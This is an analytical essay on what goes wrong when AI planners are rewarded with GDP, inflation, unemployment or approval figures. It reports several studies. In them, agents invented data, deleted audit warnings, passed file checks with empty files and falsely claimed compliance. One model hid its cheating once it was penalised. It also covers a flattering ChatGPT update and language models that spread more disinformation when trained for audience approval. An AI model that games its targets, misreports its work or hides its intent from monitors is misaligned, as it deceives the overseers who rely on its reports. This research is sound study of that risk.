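*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents break rules to meet targets in 40 simulated workplaces. In one, an agent had to recruit at least 50 eligible patients a day for a clinical trial. The records held 55 patients, but only 30 met the medical limit of 10.0 on a laboratory test. The other 25 had a result of 10.5. An agent running on the model MiniMax-M2.7 treated these as probable data entry errors, replaced all 25 results with invented ones and met its quota.

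Across 12 models, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20, with GPT-5.5 at 21.2 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 43.8 percent. Some agents invented data or altered the statistical results of failed experiments. Others deleted audit warnings, or created empty files to pass a check that tested only whether the files existed.

Li and colleagues ran each scenario twice, once with an order to reach the target and once with the target described only as desirable. In the pairs where both runs worked, agents broke the rules 34 percent of the time with the order and 29 percent without it. Removing the order would therefore prevent only a small part of the rule-breaking.

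When Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own violations, most models recognised more than 80 percent of them as unethical. Newer models had lower violation rates than their predecessors in five of nine model families and higher rates in the other four. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 6.3 to 21.2 percent.

These rates don't predict how often agents cheat at real work, because the researchers designed the scenarios to make cheating tempting. The rates also varied widely with the setting. Agents manipulated their data in 66.7 percent of runs when preparing a journal article, but in only 4.5 percent when doing a very similar task for a grant renewal.

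Pressure to finish a task has a similar effect to a numerical target. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule, such as paying a bill that still lacked a signature. In one condition, the software told them to see the task through and sent them back to work whenever they stopped early. Across 12 openly available models, this raised the average violation rate from 32.2 to 43.6 percent for rules written in company documents. When the user stated the same rule in the request, the rate was 4.7 percent without the pressure and 8.5 percent with it.

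Nearly all the agents that broke a documented rule had already opened the document containing it, so ignorance explains very little of the rule-breaking. Most often, they used an emergency option meant for other situations. In a payment task, one agent noted that the option was for payments a bank had returned, then used it anyway. One agent forged an approval from the chief financial officer and submitted a report to a regulator.

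Lee and colleagues also examined what agents reported after 178 of the violations that occurred only under pressure. In 60 cases, about a third, the agent falsely said it had complied. In 67 it disclosed the violation, sometimes with an excuse. In most of the others, it described the action without mentioning that it broke a rule. One agent sent a public notice to thousands of subscribers and then reported that it was still a draft.

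The researchers caught these cases because they scored each run from the server's records, which the agents could not edit. A government would not have this protection if it let an AI system both run a jobs programme and compile the programme's results.

AI agents may also fabricate information when they have no target to gain from. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), a study from JPMorgan Chase, finds that agents invent details such as error codes when no honest answer would satisfy all their instructions, and that they keep doing so once they have started. If an official demands a growth figure from an agent that lacks the data and forbids it to say so, the agent will probably invent one.

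### Penalties and audits

Penalising an AI system when developers see it gaming may only teach it to hide the gaming. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tested this on a model that cheated on coding tasks, in OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. When they penalised the model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. They therefore advise developers not to put strong training pressure on written reasoning, which is one of the few places where people can see a system plan its gaming.

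Penalties based on audits have a similar weakness. Suppose a planner gains 10 points for a false figure if nobody notices and loses 20 if an auditor does. If auditors catch 90 percent of clumsy falsifications and 10 percent of careful ones, a clumsy one loses 17 points on average and a careful one gains 7. Training would remove the clumsy kind and strengthen the careful kind. The penalty would have to exceed 90 points for careful falsifications to lose points on average.

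Large penalties can also discourage good behaviour. In *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) study organisations that train a shared AI model without pooling their data, and that may cheat on the tests used to reward them. They find that sanctions can be too weak to stop harmful gaming but still strong enough to discourage useful cooperation. A planner facing a penalty of more than 90 points might similarly avoid any honest policy that an auditor could mistake for a trick.

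Kim and colleagues suggest mixing public tests with private ones and concentrating audits on the participants with the most room to manipulate their scores. They measure this room by how much a participant can raise its score for each unit of welfare lost. A government could use the same idea to decide which figures to audit first. In Martinez's data, that would mean auditing public investment before exports.

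Auditors could also treat their findings like a held-out indicator and use them only to decide whether to keep a planner. But if the government keeps replacing planners until one passes an audit, that planner may be honest, or it may be gaming the indicators in ways the auditors can't detect.

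## When GDP, inflation and unemployment part from welfare

GDP, inflation and unemployment can all improve while people's lives get worse, even when nobody games the figures and statisticians measure them perfectly. Two short formulas are enough to show how. Suppose a country's output equals the hours its people work, h, and they consume everything they produce. Extra consumption matters less to them as they get richer, and each extra hour of work tires them more than the last:

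output = h

welfare = ln(h) − h²/2

| Hours and output | Welfare |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.42 |
| 0.5 | −0.82 |
| 1 | −0.50 |
| 1.1 | −0.51 |
| 1.5 | −0.72 |
| 2 | −1.31 |

Welfare changes with hours at the rate 1/h − h, so it rises until h = 1 and falls after that. Someone who saw only data from below h = 1 would conclude that output always rises and falls with welfare. But a planner rewarded for output would raise hours past 1. At h = 2, output is double its level at h = 1, but welfare has fallen from −0.5 to about −1.31, which is as bad as a 55 percent pay cut with no change in hours. A slight overshoot does little harm. At h = 1.1, the loss is equivalent to a pay cut of about 1 percent.

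Welfare also depends on the source of the growth. If an invention doubles what people produce in an hour, welfare at h = 1 rises from −0.5 to about 0.19. The planner would get the same reward for doubling everyone's hours, which doesn't require an invention.

Investment can also make GDP diverge from welfare, because GDP includes factories and machines, which people can't consume. In a standard model where a third of income goes to the owners of capital, long-run consumption is highest when the country invests a third of its output. If it invests two thirds instead, output ends up 41 percent higher and consumption 29 percent lower.

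### A growth reward in TaxAI

TaxAI, the simulation in which households learned to lower their tax bills legally, combines hours, investment and inequality. Mi and colleagues give each household almost the same utility as in the example above:

utility = ln(c) − h³/3

Here c is consumption and h is hours worked. Households can save but not borrow. Each household's productivity changes over time, and very rarely a household becomes, by chance, about 500 times as productive as average. A single firm turns labour and capital into goods, and the government sets taxes and the share of GDP it spends. A run ends after 300 years, or earlier if inequality passes a limit or the economy breaks down in some other way.

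When the government's goal is growth, its reward is each year's GDP growth rate. Mi and colleagues describe the results for one learning algorithm, MADDPG, in an economy of 100 households. Early in training, the government raised taxes on income and wealth, which reduced inequality and helped the economy last longer. Households worked more and consumed less, and their savings gave the firm more capital, so output rose while utility fell. Later in training, the wealthy sharply increased their consumption, while everyone else went on working slightly more and consuming slightly less.

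| Households | Average consumption | Average yearly utility |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthiest 10% | 44 million | 8.7 |
| Middle 40% | 640,000 | −24.1 |
| Poorest 50% | 230,000 | −25.6 |

The wealthiest tenth accounted for about 92 percent of consumption. The wealthy had about 33 points more utility than the middle class and consumed 69 times as much, but the extra consumption adds only about 4 points because utility rises with the logarithm of consumption. Most of the difference probably comes from the longer hours that other households worked.

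GDP per head was 11 million with MADDPG and 17 million with another algorithm, HATRPO, so the figures only partly support Mi and colleagues' conclusion that MADDPG reached the highest GDP but lowered welfare. Some of the low utility under MADDPG may be due to a less effective algorithm rather than a trade-off between GDP and welfare.

In a separate task, the government's reward was the sum of all households' utilities. The table compares seven learning algorithms, again with 100 households:

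| Algorithm | Welfare when aiming for welfare | GDP per head when aiming for welfare | GDP per head when aiming for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMFAC | 3,722 | 2.8 million | 12 million |
| MAPPO | 3,335 | 7.3 million | 7.3 million |
| HAA2C | 2,113 | 14 million | 14 million |
| HAPPO | 1,986 | 16 million | 16 million |
| HATRPO | 1,945 | 17 million | 17 million |
| MADDPG | 1,345 | 1.0 million | 11 million |
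| IPPO | 1,036 | 8.4 million | 16 million |

The five algorithms with the highest welfare rank in exactly the reverse order by GDP. BMFAC achieved nearly twice the welfare of HATRPO with a sixth of its GDP. But MADDPG had the lowest GDP of all and the second-lowest welfare, so low GDP did not guarantee high welfare.

Changing the goal from welfare to growth multiplied GDP by 11 under MADDPG and by more than four under BMFAC. But four of the seven algorithms reached the same GDP with either goal, so the choice of algorithm could matter more than the choice of reward. Each algorithm also trained both the households and the government, so the comparison mixes the effects of the two.

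TaxAI shows that GDP and welfare can diverge widely in a reasonably detailed simulated economy, but not how widely they would in a real one. The simulated households are rational, the labour market always clears, and the model leaves out illness, pollution and unpaid care. Mi and colleagues warn that their work "must not be rashly applied to the real world".

### GDP and welfare across countries

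The best-known comparison of GDP with welfare in real countries is by the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow. Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP?*, imagine someone who will live as a random person in some country, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor or how long they will live. They ask what fraction of American consumption, λ, would make a random life in the United States equally attractive. In a simplified version, the answer is

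log λ = u × (e − e_US)/e_US + log(c/c_US) + v(l) − v(l_US) − ½(s² − s²_US)

Here e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, and l is leisure, including housework and other unpaid work at home. The variance of the logarithm of consumption, s², measures inequality. The value of a year of life in the country is u, and the value of leisure is v.

In 2005, French GDP per person was 67 percent of the American figure, and consumption per person was 60 percent. But French people lived about three years longer, worked 535 hours per person a year compared with 877, and had more equal consumption. Each of these advantages added roughly 10 percentage points, which brought French welfare to 92 percent of the American level. Poorer countries were usually further behind the United States in welfare than in GDP per person, because their people had shorter lives and more unequal consumption.

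Across countries, GDP per person and this measure of welfare have a correlation of 0.98, but in the 13 countries with detailed data they typically differed by about 35 percent. Both can be true because some countries are dozens of times richer than others, so an error of a third hardly affects the ranking. A planner chooses between policies within one country, where an error of that size would be much larger than the effect of almost any policy. The high correlation is therefore weak evidence that GDP would be a good reward.

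GDP can also understate progress. Between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, welfare grew faster than income, averaging 3.1 percent a year compared with 2.1 percent, mainly because people in most regions lived longer. A planner rewarded for GDP growth would have received no direct credit for those extra years of life.

Jones and Klenow's welfare measure applies one set of preferences to every country and leaves out illness, the environment, safety and political freedom. According to their *Appendix for "Beyond GDP?"* (2016), it also assumes that consumption grows steadily and that leisure and death rates at each age stay fixed. The measure is therefore less suited to periods of rapid change, when a government would most want to know what an AI planner was doing.

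### Income and happiness

Growth may do less good than it seems, even when nobody gives up leisure to achieve it. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that average happiness had not risen as the country grew richer. One explanation is that people judge their income against other people's, so they gain little when everyone's income rises together. Another is that they get used to what they have.

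In 2008, Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged Richard Easterlin's claim that long-run economic growth does not raise happiness. They found that people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives, and found no income level at which the benefit stops. They also attributed part of the apparent lack of a link to poor data. For example, Japanese life satisfaction had seemed flat during decades of rapid growth partly because the survey questions had changed. Easterlin replied that happiness still has not risen more in countries with faster long-run growth. American data fit his view better, since real GDP per head has more than doubled since the early 1970s but the share of people who say they are very happy has not risen.

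A related dispute about individuals was resolved more clearly. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day mood stopped improving above an income of about $75,000 a year, but Matthew Killingsworth found no such limit in 2021. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the data with Barbara Mellers and concluded in 2023 that the benefit levels off only for roughly the unhappiest fifth of people. All three studies compared people with different incomes, so they can't show what happens when a whole country gets richer.

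Researchers on both sides broadly agree that a given percentage increase in income goes with a similar gain in satisfaction for rich and poor people. An extra dollar therefore adds much more to a poor person's satisfaction. Suppose nine people each have an income of 10, one person has 110, and total income grows by 10 percent. If the richest person gets all the growth, the sum of the natural logarithms of all ten incomes rises by 0.17. If everyone's income rises by 10 percent, the sum rises by 0.95, nearly six times as much. A planner rewarded for GDP growth would receive the same reward in both cases.

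### How much unemployment and inflation hurt

Economists sometimes add the unemployment and inflation rates to form a "misery index", which gives a point of each equal weight. Life satisfaction surveys suggest that a point of unemployment is worse. Using European data from 1975 to 1991, Rafael Di Tella, Robert MacCulloch and Andrew Oswald estimated that one extra point of unemployment lowers average satisfaction as much as 1.7 extra points of inflation. David Blanchflower and colleagues, with European data up to 2013, put the ratio above five. The ratio is uncertain, and neither study covers the inflation of the early 2020s.

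Suppose a planner can cut inflation by 2 points by letting unemployment rise by 1.5 points. The misery index improves by half a point. But the extra unemployment does as much harm as 2.55 points of inflation under the lower estimate, and 7.5 points with a ratio of five. Both outweigh the 2 points gained.

Averages also hide how concentrated the harm is. Inflation affects nearly everyone a little, while unemployment severely harms a few people. When people lose their jobs, their satisfaction with life falls by much more than the lost income alone would explain, perhaps because they also lose status, routine and company.

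The current inflation rate doesn't show the lasting effect of past inflation. If prices rise by 20 percent over three years and wages by 15 percent, pay buys about 4 percent less. When inflation then returns to 2 percent, the central bank has met its target, but the lost purchasing power doesn't come back by itself. Haldar (2026) notes in *Everyman Economics* that only 24 percent of Americans call the economy good or excellent and that the cost of living is voters' top concern, even though US growth remains resilient. Lost purchasing power may partly explain this.

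### Hitting a target the wrong way

A planner with an inflation target could meet it by causing a sudden recession. The Lucas critique example used the rule unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation). If people instead expect each year's inflation to match the previous year's, the planner must let unemployment rise to 7 percent to cut inflation from 6 percent to 2 percent in one year. If the planner cuts inflation by one point a year over four years, unemployment is 5.5 percent in each of them.

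Both routes cause the same total unemployment under this rule. But in a labour force the size of America's, the fast route puts an extra 3.4 million people out of work at once, while the slow route puts out 850,000 at a time. With 3.4 million more people competing for jobs, the unemployed would probably take longer to find work. A planner penalised each year for the squared gap between inflation and its target would lose no points on the fast route and 14 on the slow one, so it would choose the fast route and cause a recession.

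Human officials have made a similar choice. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates steeply around 1980. US inflation fell from 13.5 percent in 1980 to 3.2 percent in 1983, while unemployment peaked at 10.8 percent. Economists still disagree about whether a slower approach would have worked. The Federal Reserve had to weigh the lost jobs, which a planner rewarded only for lowering inflation would ignore.

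An unemployment target can come at the expense of pay. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model the US economy up to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, such as management, sales and office jobs. The damage to those workers depends on how fast their wages can fall:

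| Outcome in 2030 | Wages adjust slowly | Wages adjust freely |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 11.9% | 3.1% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +32.4% | +36.6% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | −11.5% | −42.2% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | +33.6% | +70.1% |

A planner rewarded for low unemployment would have a reason to remove whatever stops wages from falling, such as minimum wages or union contracts. GDP would rise too, so the policy would seem to succeed on both measures. But pay in cognitive jobs would be 42 percent lower than without AI.

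This outcome isn't necessarily worse overall. Total labour income is slightly higher when wages adjust freely, and unemployment hurts people beyond the loss of pay. But judging the outcome requires comparing the jobs saved with the pay lost, and the unemployment rate doesn't measure pay.

### Could AI itself widen the gap?

Korinek and colleagues compare three scenarios against an economy without AI. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios and stress that they "are not predictions".

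| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

Total labour income is almost the same in all three scenarios. In the extreme scenario, GDP is about a third higher than it would have been without AI, but labour's share of it falls from 60 to 45 percent, so almost all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would fully compensate cognitive workers and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20 percent ahead. They know of no precedent for a transfer that large in response to new technology. People who relied on it would also be exposed to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit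 and colleagues describe.

The result for wages depends on how easily the economy can add capital. If it can add capital only slowly, average pay in the extreme scenario ends up 9.2 percent lower than without AI. If it can add as much as it needs without offering investors a higher return, average pay is 30.1 percent higher. GDP rises in both cases, by 21.3 and 43.3 percent respectively, so a planner that watched only GDP could not tell whether average pay had risen or fallen.

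Nothing like this had happened by mid-2026. Fortune (2026) reported that US unemployment was 4.2 percent in June and that Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist who also worked on the scenarios, had found no significant effect of AI on the labour market. The effects may stay small, or they may have barely begun.

The scenarios also leave out a possible brake on growth, the fall in demand when workers lose their jobs and spend less. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, argues that large-scale automation would raise investment's share of output and shrink the consumer market, which could reduce the returns to AI innovation. In that case GDP growth would depend on how widely income is spread, and a planner with a long enough horizon would have some reason to care about that distribution.

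In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle argues that growth comes from meeting human needs and wants, so a technology's capabilities don't determine how much it adds to growth. Printing and electricity transformed society, but they stopped driving growth as they became cheap. In the mid-19th century, people had to work about three hours to pay for an hour of good reading light. By the late 20th century, they had to work less than half a second. Electricity generation is now only about 2 percent of British GDP.

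In what economists call the Baumol effect, spending shifts towards work that is hard to make more productive, such as health care and teaching. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, observes that another doubling of agricultural productivity would barely raise GDP. If food production accounts for 1 percent of spending, doubling its productivity frees only about half a percent of the economy's resources for other uses.

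*A.I. and Our Economic Future* reaches a similar conclusion about AI using the idea of "weak links". According to the essay, a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to do the other parts of their jobs. In an illustrative calculation by Jones, described in Conversable Economist (2026), AI that replaced all cognitive labour would raise GDP by only 19 percent.

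Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. Even that would roughly double income in 15 years. They accept that standard theory allows growth to explode, but list five conditions that would all have to hold:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
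- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI has automated.
- Somebody can afford the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy too much value.
- AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

AI that automated research would probably speed up automation elsewhere, so all five conditions are more likely to hold than if they were independent. Even so, Moll and Imas have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

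These are good reasons to doubt the 15.4 percent figure, but they are less reassuring about welfare. In the substantial scenario, where growth is 5.4 percent, GDP is 8.3 percent higher than without AI, but labour income is only 1.4 percent higher. Coyle is right that growth depends on what people want, but markets respond only to people with money to spend. If most new income goes to the owners of capital, firms will increasingly serve those owners' wants.

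### Benefits that GDP leaves out

AI can also raise welfare without raising GDP, because many people pay nothing for it, or far less than it is worth to them. Economists call the difference consumer surplus. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates it by asking Americans whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for various sums. Multiplying the average value by the number of users gives a yearly surplus of $116 billion in July 2025 and $183 billion in July 2026.

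Haldar reports US GDP of $32.3 trillion, so the 2026 surplus equals about 0.6 percent of GDP. The surplus grew over the year by about 0.2 percent of GDP, which is small relative to total output but not to annual growth of 2 or 3 percent. A planner rewarded for GDP would have little reason to encourage these free services. If it replaced a free tool with a paid one of the same quality, GDP would rise and users would be worse off.

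The surplus depends heavily on a minority who value AI highly. In figures published by the Ivey Business School, Avinash Collis, one of the Stanford researchers, estimated it at $97 billion for 2024 by multiplying 82.3 million users by $98 a month. Only 50.6 percent of the people asked preferred to keep AI when offered $3 to give it up for a month, and 46.5 percent when offered $7. The typical person therefore valued a month of access at a few dollars, while 12.2 percent would have turned down $400.

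Willingness to accept money is itself a proxy for welfare. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and they may want a service mainly because everyone else has it. In an experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, students wanted payment to leave TikTok on their own, but many would have paid for everyone, including themselves, to leave. The same could apply to AI tools that help jobseekers write applications, if employers raise their expectations in response. An opinion article in the Gulf Times similarly argues that when all competitors use AI marketing to influence consumers, neither consumers nor GDP gain.

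GDP may exaggerate AI's contribution in the short run. According to an article published by the IMF (2026), GDP includes the enormous spending on data centres but misses much of the productivity that AI brings to other industries. *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026) reports that the Nobel laureate Michael Spence expects AI's transformation of the economy to barely show up in statistics, though it could widen wealth inequality.

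### Data that would show how far the gap widens

A first step would be to collect better data on AI use. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, want statistical agencies to record which AI services firms buy, and labour surveys to ask which tasks people do, how long each takes and what technology they use. They compare AI to the steam engine. Tables of what each industry bought and sold would have shown more engines and more cotton, but not the move of work from homes to factories, which changed how people lived and worked.

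To measure welfare as well, governments would have to follow the same households over several years and link their income, hours, health and life satisfaction. Researchers could then compare regions where AI spreads quickly with similar regions where it spreads slowly. If GDP grew faster in the high-AI regions but the typical household's consumption and life satisfaction did not, or if people there worked longer hours or died younger, welfare would be falling behind GDP. If people gained free time, better health or useful free services that GDP did not record, GDP would be understating the benefits.

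In the substantial scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60 to about 56 percent by 2030, almost as much as it fell in the United States over the four decades after 1980. A fall that fast would be an early sign that GDP was becoming a worse guide to most people's income, unless taxes and transfers made up the difference.

For AI planners, simulations that track welfare as optimisation increases could provide some of the evidence sooner. To isolate the harm from a growth reward, researchers would have to change only the planner's reward, keep the households and the learning algorithm fixed, and publish hours worked, consumption and utility for every income group.

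## What happens when public approval is the reward

A planner whose reward is GDP has to change the economy or its records, but one whose reward is public approval can also influence the people who give it. Suppose a planner runs a city's buses, and its reward is the share of survey respondents who say they are satisfied with the service. It can raise that share by running more buses, but also by persuading residents that the service is better than it is, lowering their expectations, or making dissatisfied residents less likely to answer. Byrnes's warning that a system may manipulate the feedback meant to correct it is especially relevant here, because that feedback is the whole reward.

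Even a planner that only tries to serve people can go wrong, because approval depends on what people notice. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending but not for preparedness spending. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in later damage. A planner trained on votes would learn to neglect flood defences and compensate flood victims generously.

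### A rule that players voted for

The best evidence in favour of approval as a reward comes from a game in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), for which Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained a system to win votes among groups of four players. In each round, one player gets 10 coins and the other three each get the same amount, between 2 and 10. Every player decides how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a rule then divides it among the players. After ten rounds under each of two rules, the players vote on which rule to play under again for real money.

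If the rule divides the fund equally, players get back only 0.4 coins for each coin they contribute, so contributions tend to fall. Paying players in proportion to what they put in solves this but favours whoever started with more. A third rule pays players in proportion to the share of their own coins they contribute. The table shows what each rule pays when the rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins and three poor players each contribute both of their coins. The last column gives the share of the vote the AI system won against that rule, across all starting amounts.

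| Rule | Paid to the rich player | Paid to each poor player | Votes for the AI's rule instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to share of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

The AI's rule resembles the third rule, but it pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins. It won 63.3 percent of votes against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned money for each vote. It did not beat the third rule in every case. When the starting amounts were most unequal, it got 47.4 percent of votes, which was not reliably different from a tie.

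Training the system on live players would have taken too long, so Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate how earlier participants had played and voted. They then rewarded the system for winning these virtual players' votes. They also trained a second system on virtual players who maximised their own earnings. When starting amounts were unequal, the second system paid mostly the poor majority. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less. Of the real players, 57.2 percent preferred the first system.

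The majority in this game had a reason to treat the rich player well because it needed that player's coins. A minority with nothing the majority needs would not have this protection, and Koster and colleagues accept that their method could lead to a "tyranny of the majority".

The players had also experienced both rules before they voted, and the system could not talk to them or choose who voted. It could do little to win votes except give the players a rule they liked. The result is good evidence that approval can work as a reward under those conditions, but a government's planner would rarely face them.

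Tacchetti and colleagues, from the same research group, later described a version that started from a random rule and improved it through repeated rounds of human votes and retraining. After about seven rounds, the rule was more popular than strong rules that people had designed. They warn that participants who know their votes will train a system may vote strategically to influence it.

*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) describes another game, in which a system was rewarded for the players' total earnings instead of their votes. Players received money from a shared pool that lasted only if they gave enough of it back. After studying what the system had learned, the researchers wrote a simple rule that shared the pool more equally when it was nearly full. In the final comparison, players earned more under a retrained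 system than under the simple rule, but they clearly preferred the rule. They found it fairer and easier to understand, and it did leave their earnings more equal. Approval can therefore reflect things that a measure of income leaves out, although a clear explanation of the rule may also have made it more popular.

### Language models that compete for an audience

Systems that can talk have more ways to win approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to sell products, win votes for political candidates and attract readers on social media. Each model wrote two messages about a real product, candidate or news story. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who each commented on the messages and picked one. Training then made the model more likely to write messages like the one the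 majority picked. In the version shown below, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

In each contest, a third model, GPT-4o, checked about 1,000 new messages for harmful content. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, so 50 percent is a tie.

| Contest and model | Win rate | Type of harm | Before training | After training |
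|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Election, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Election, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| | | Populist rhetoric | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
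| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models produced more false statements in most of the contests, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description never mentioned. A social media post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, but the article gave it as at least 78.

The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* makes the pattern look stronger than it is. It reports a 188.6 percent rise in social media disinformation, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, and omits Llama's decrease. It also pairs Llama's vote gain with Qwen's rises in disinformation and populism. Some of the changes are based on very few messages. For example, Qwen's misrepresentation rose from about nine sales pitches to thirteen.

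The simulated audience also limits the findings. It saw only the messages, so it could not look up a claim or learn later that it was false. When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and other demographic traits instead of by biography, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average. They tested real people only on sales, where participants chose the trained Llama's pitch 56.2 percent of the time, close to the simulated 55.9 percent. Nobody has checked whether the simulation also predicts what real voters would like.

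### Approval in Facebook and ChatGPT

Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" began as an attempt to improve on engagement. The company asked a panel of thousands of people which content they had found most meaningful, as Stray recounts for the Partnership on AI. It then trained a model to predict meaningful interactions between friends and ranked posts likely to produce them higher in the news feed. Facebook was willing to lose some engagement, and estimated that related changes to its video product cut time spent on the site by 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5 percent.

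But the survey panel could not rate every post, so the ranking relied on things Facebook could count. According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021, a like was worth one point and a substantial comment 30, so ten angry comments of that kind would count three times as much as 100 likes. Facebook's researchers warned that the system rewarded outrage, and some European political parties told the company that they had made their posts more negative in response. The documents show publishers learning to exploit a metric that Facebook had based on people's own reports, but they don't measure the effect on users' well-being.

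In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The release finished on 25 April, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The update included several changes, one of which was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

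Each change had looked beneficial by itself. A simple example shows how that can happen:

| Reply | Main reward signal | User rating |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The flattering reply scores higher than the honest one only when user ratings make up more than a third of the total reward. Suppose ratings start at 20 percent of the total, and two separate changes each add 10 percentage points. Either change alone would leave the honest reply ahead, but both together would put the flattering reply ahead.

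Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because its other evaluations looked good and the users in a small trial liked it. The trial was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, and a held-out indicator can catch a problem only if it measures something different from the reward.

The *New York Times* later reported that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of ChatGPT's success, according to The Decoder. OpenAI overruled concerns from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone when tests showed that users kept coming back, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. In October 2026, OpenAI was still working on getting ChatGPT to disagree with users when it should, the Hungarian magazine PCWPlus reported.

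The episode shows that a system can please its users in tests while experts see something wrong. It doesn't prove that user ratings caused the flattery, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI could also restore the old model in about a day, which a government could not do with a tax system.

### How well AI persuades

Experiments suggest that a planner that can talk to voters could realistically use persuasion to raise public approval. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model for persuasion made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 percent more so. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a much smaller effect. The most persuasive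 models used many factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could sway voters in real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points.

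These effects would probably be smaller outside an experiment, where people can ignore the chatbot and hear opposing arguments. The models tested are well over a year old, though, and newer ones may be more persuasive. An approval rating moves by only a few points in most months, so even a modest effect could raise a planner's reward more than a good policy would.

Persuasion can help people, as when a planner accurately explains a useful reform so that they can judge it. But an approval reward scores a true explanation and a false one the same if people believe both. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that optimising for persuasion makes false explanations more common.

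### Changing what people want

A planner could also leave people's beliefs alone and change their preferences. Suppose satisfaction with the city's buses depends on the gap between the number of daily services residents want and the number they get:

satisfaction = 100 − (services wanted − services provided)

If residents want 80 bus services and get 50, satisfaction is 70. Ten more services would raise it to 80, and so would convincing residents that a city like theirs needs only 70. If a publicity campaign to convince them costs less than ten more services, the planner will choose the campaign.

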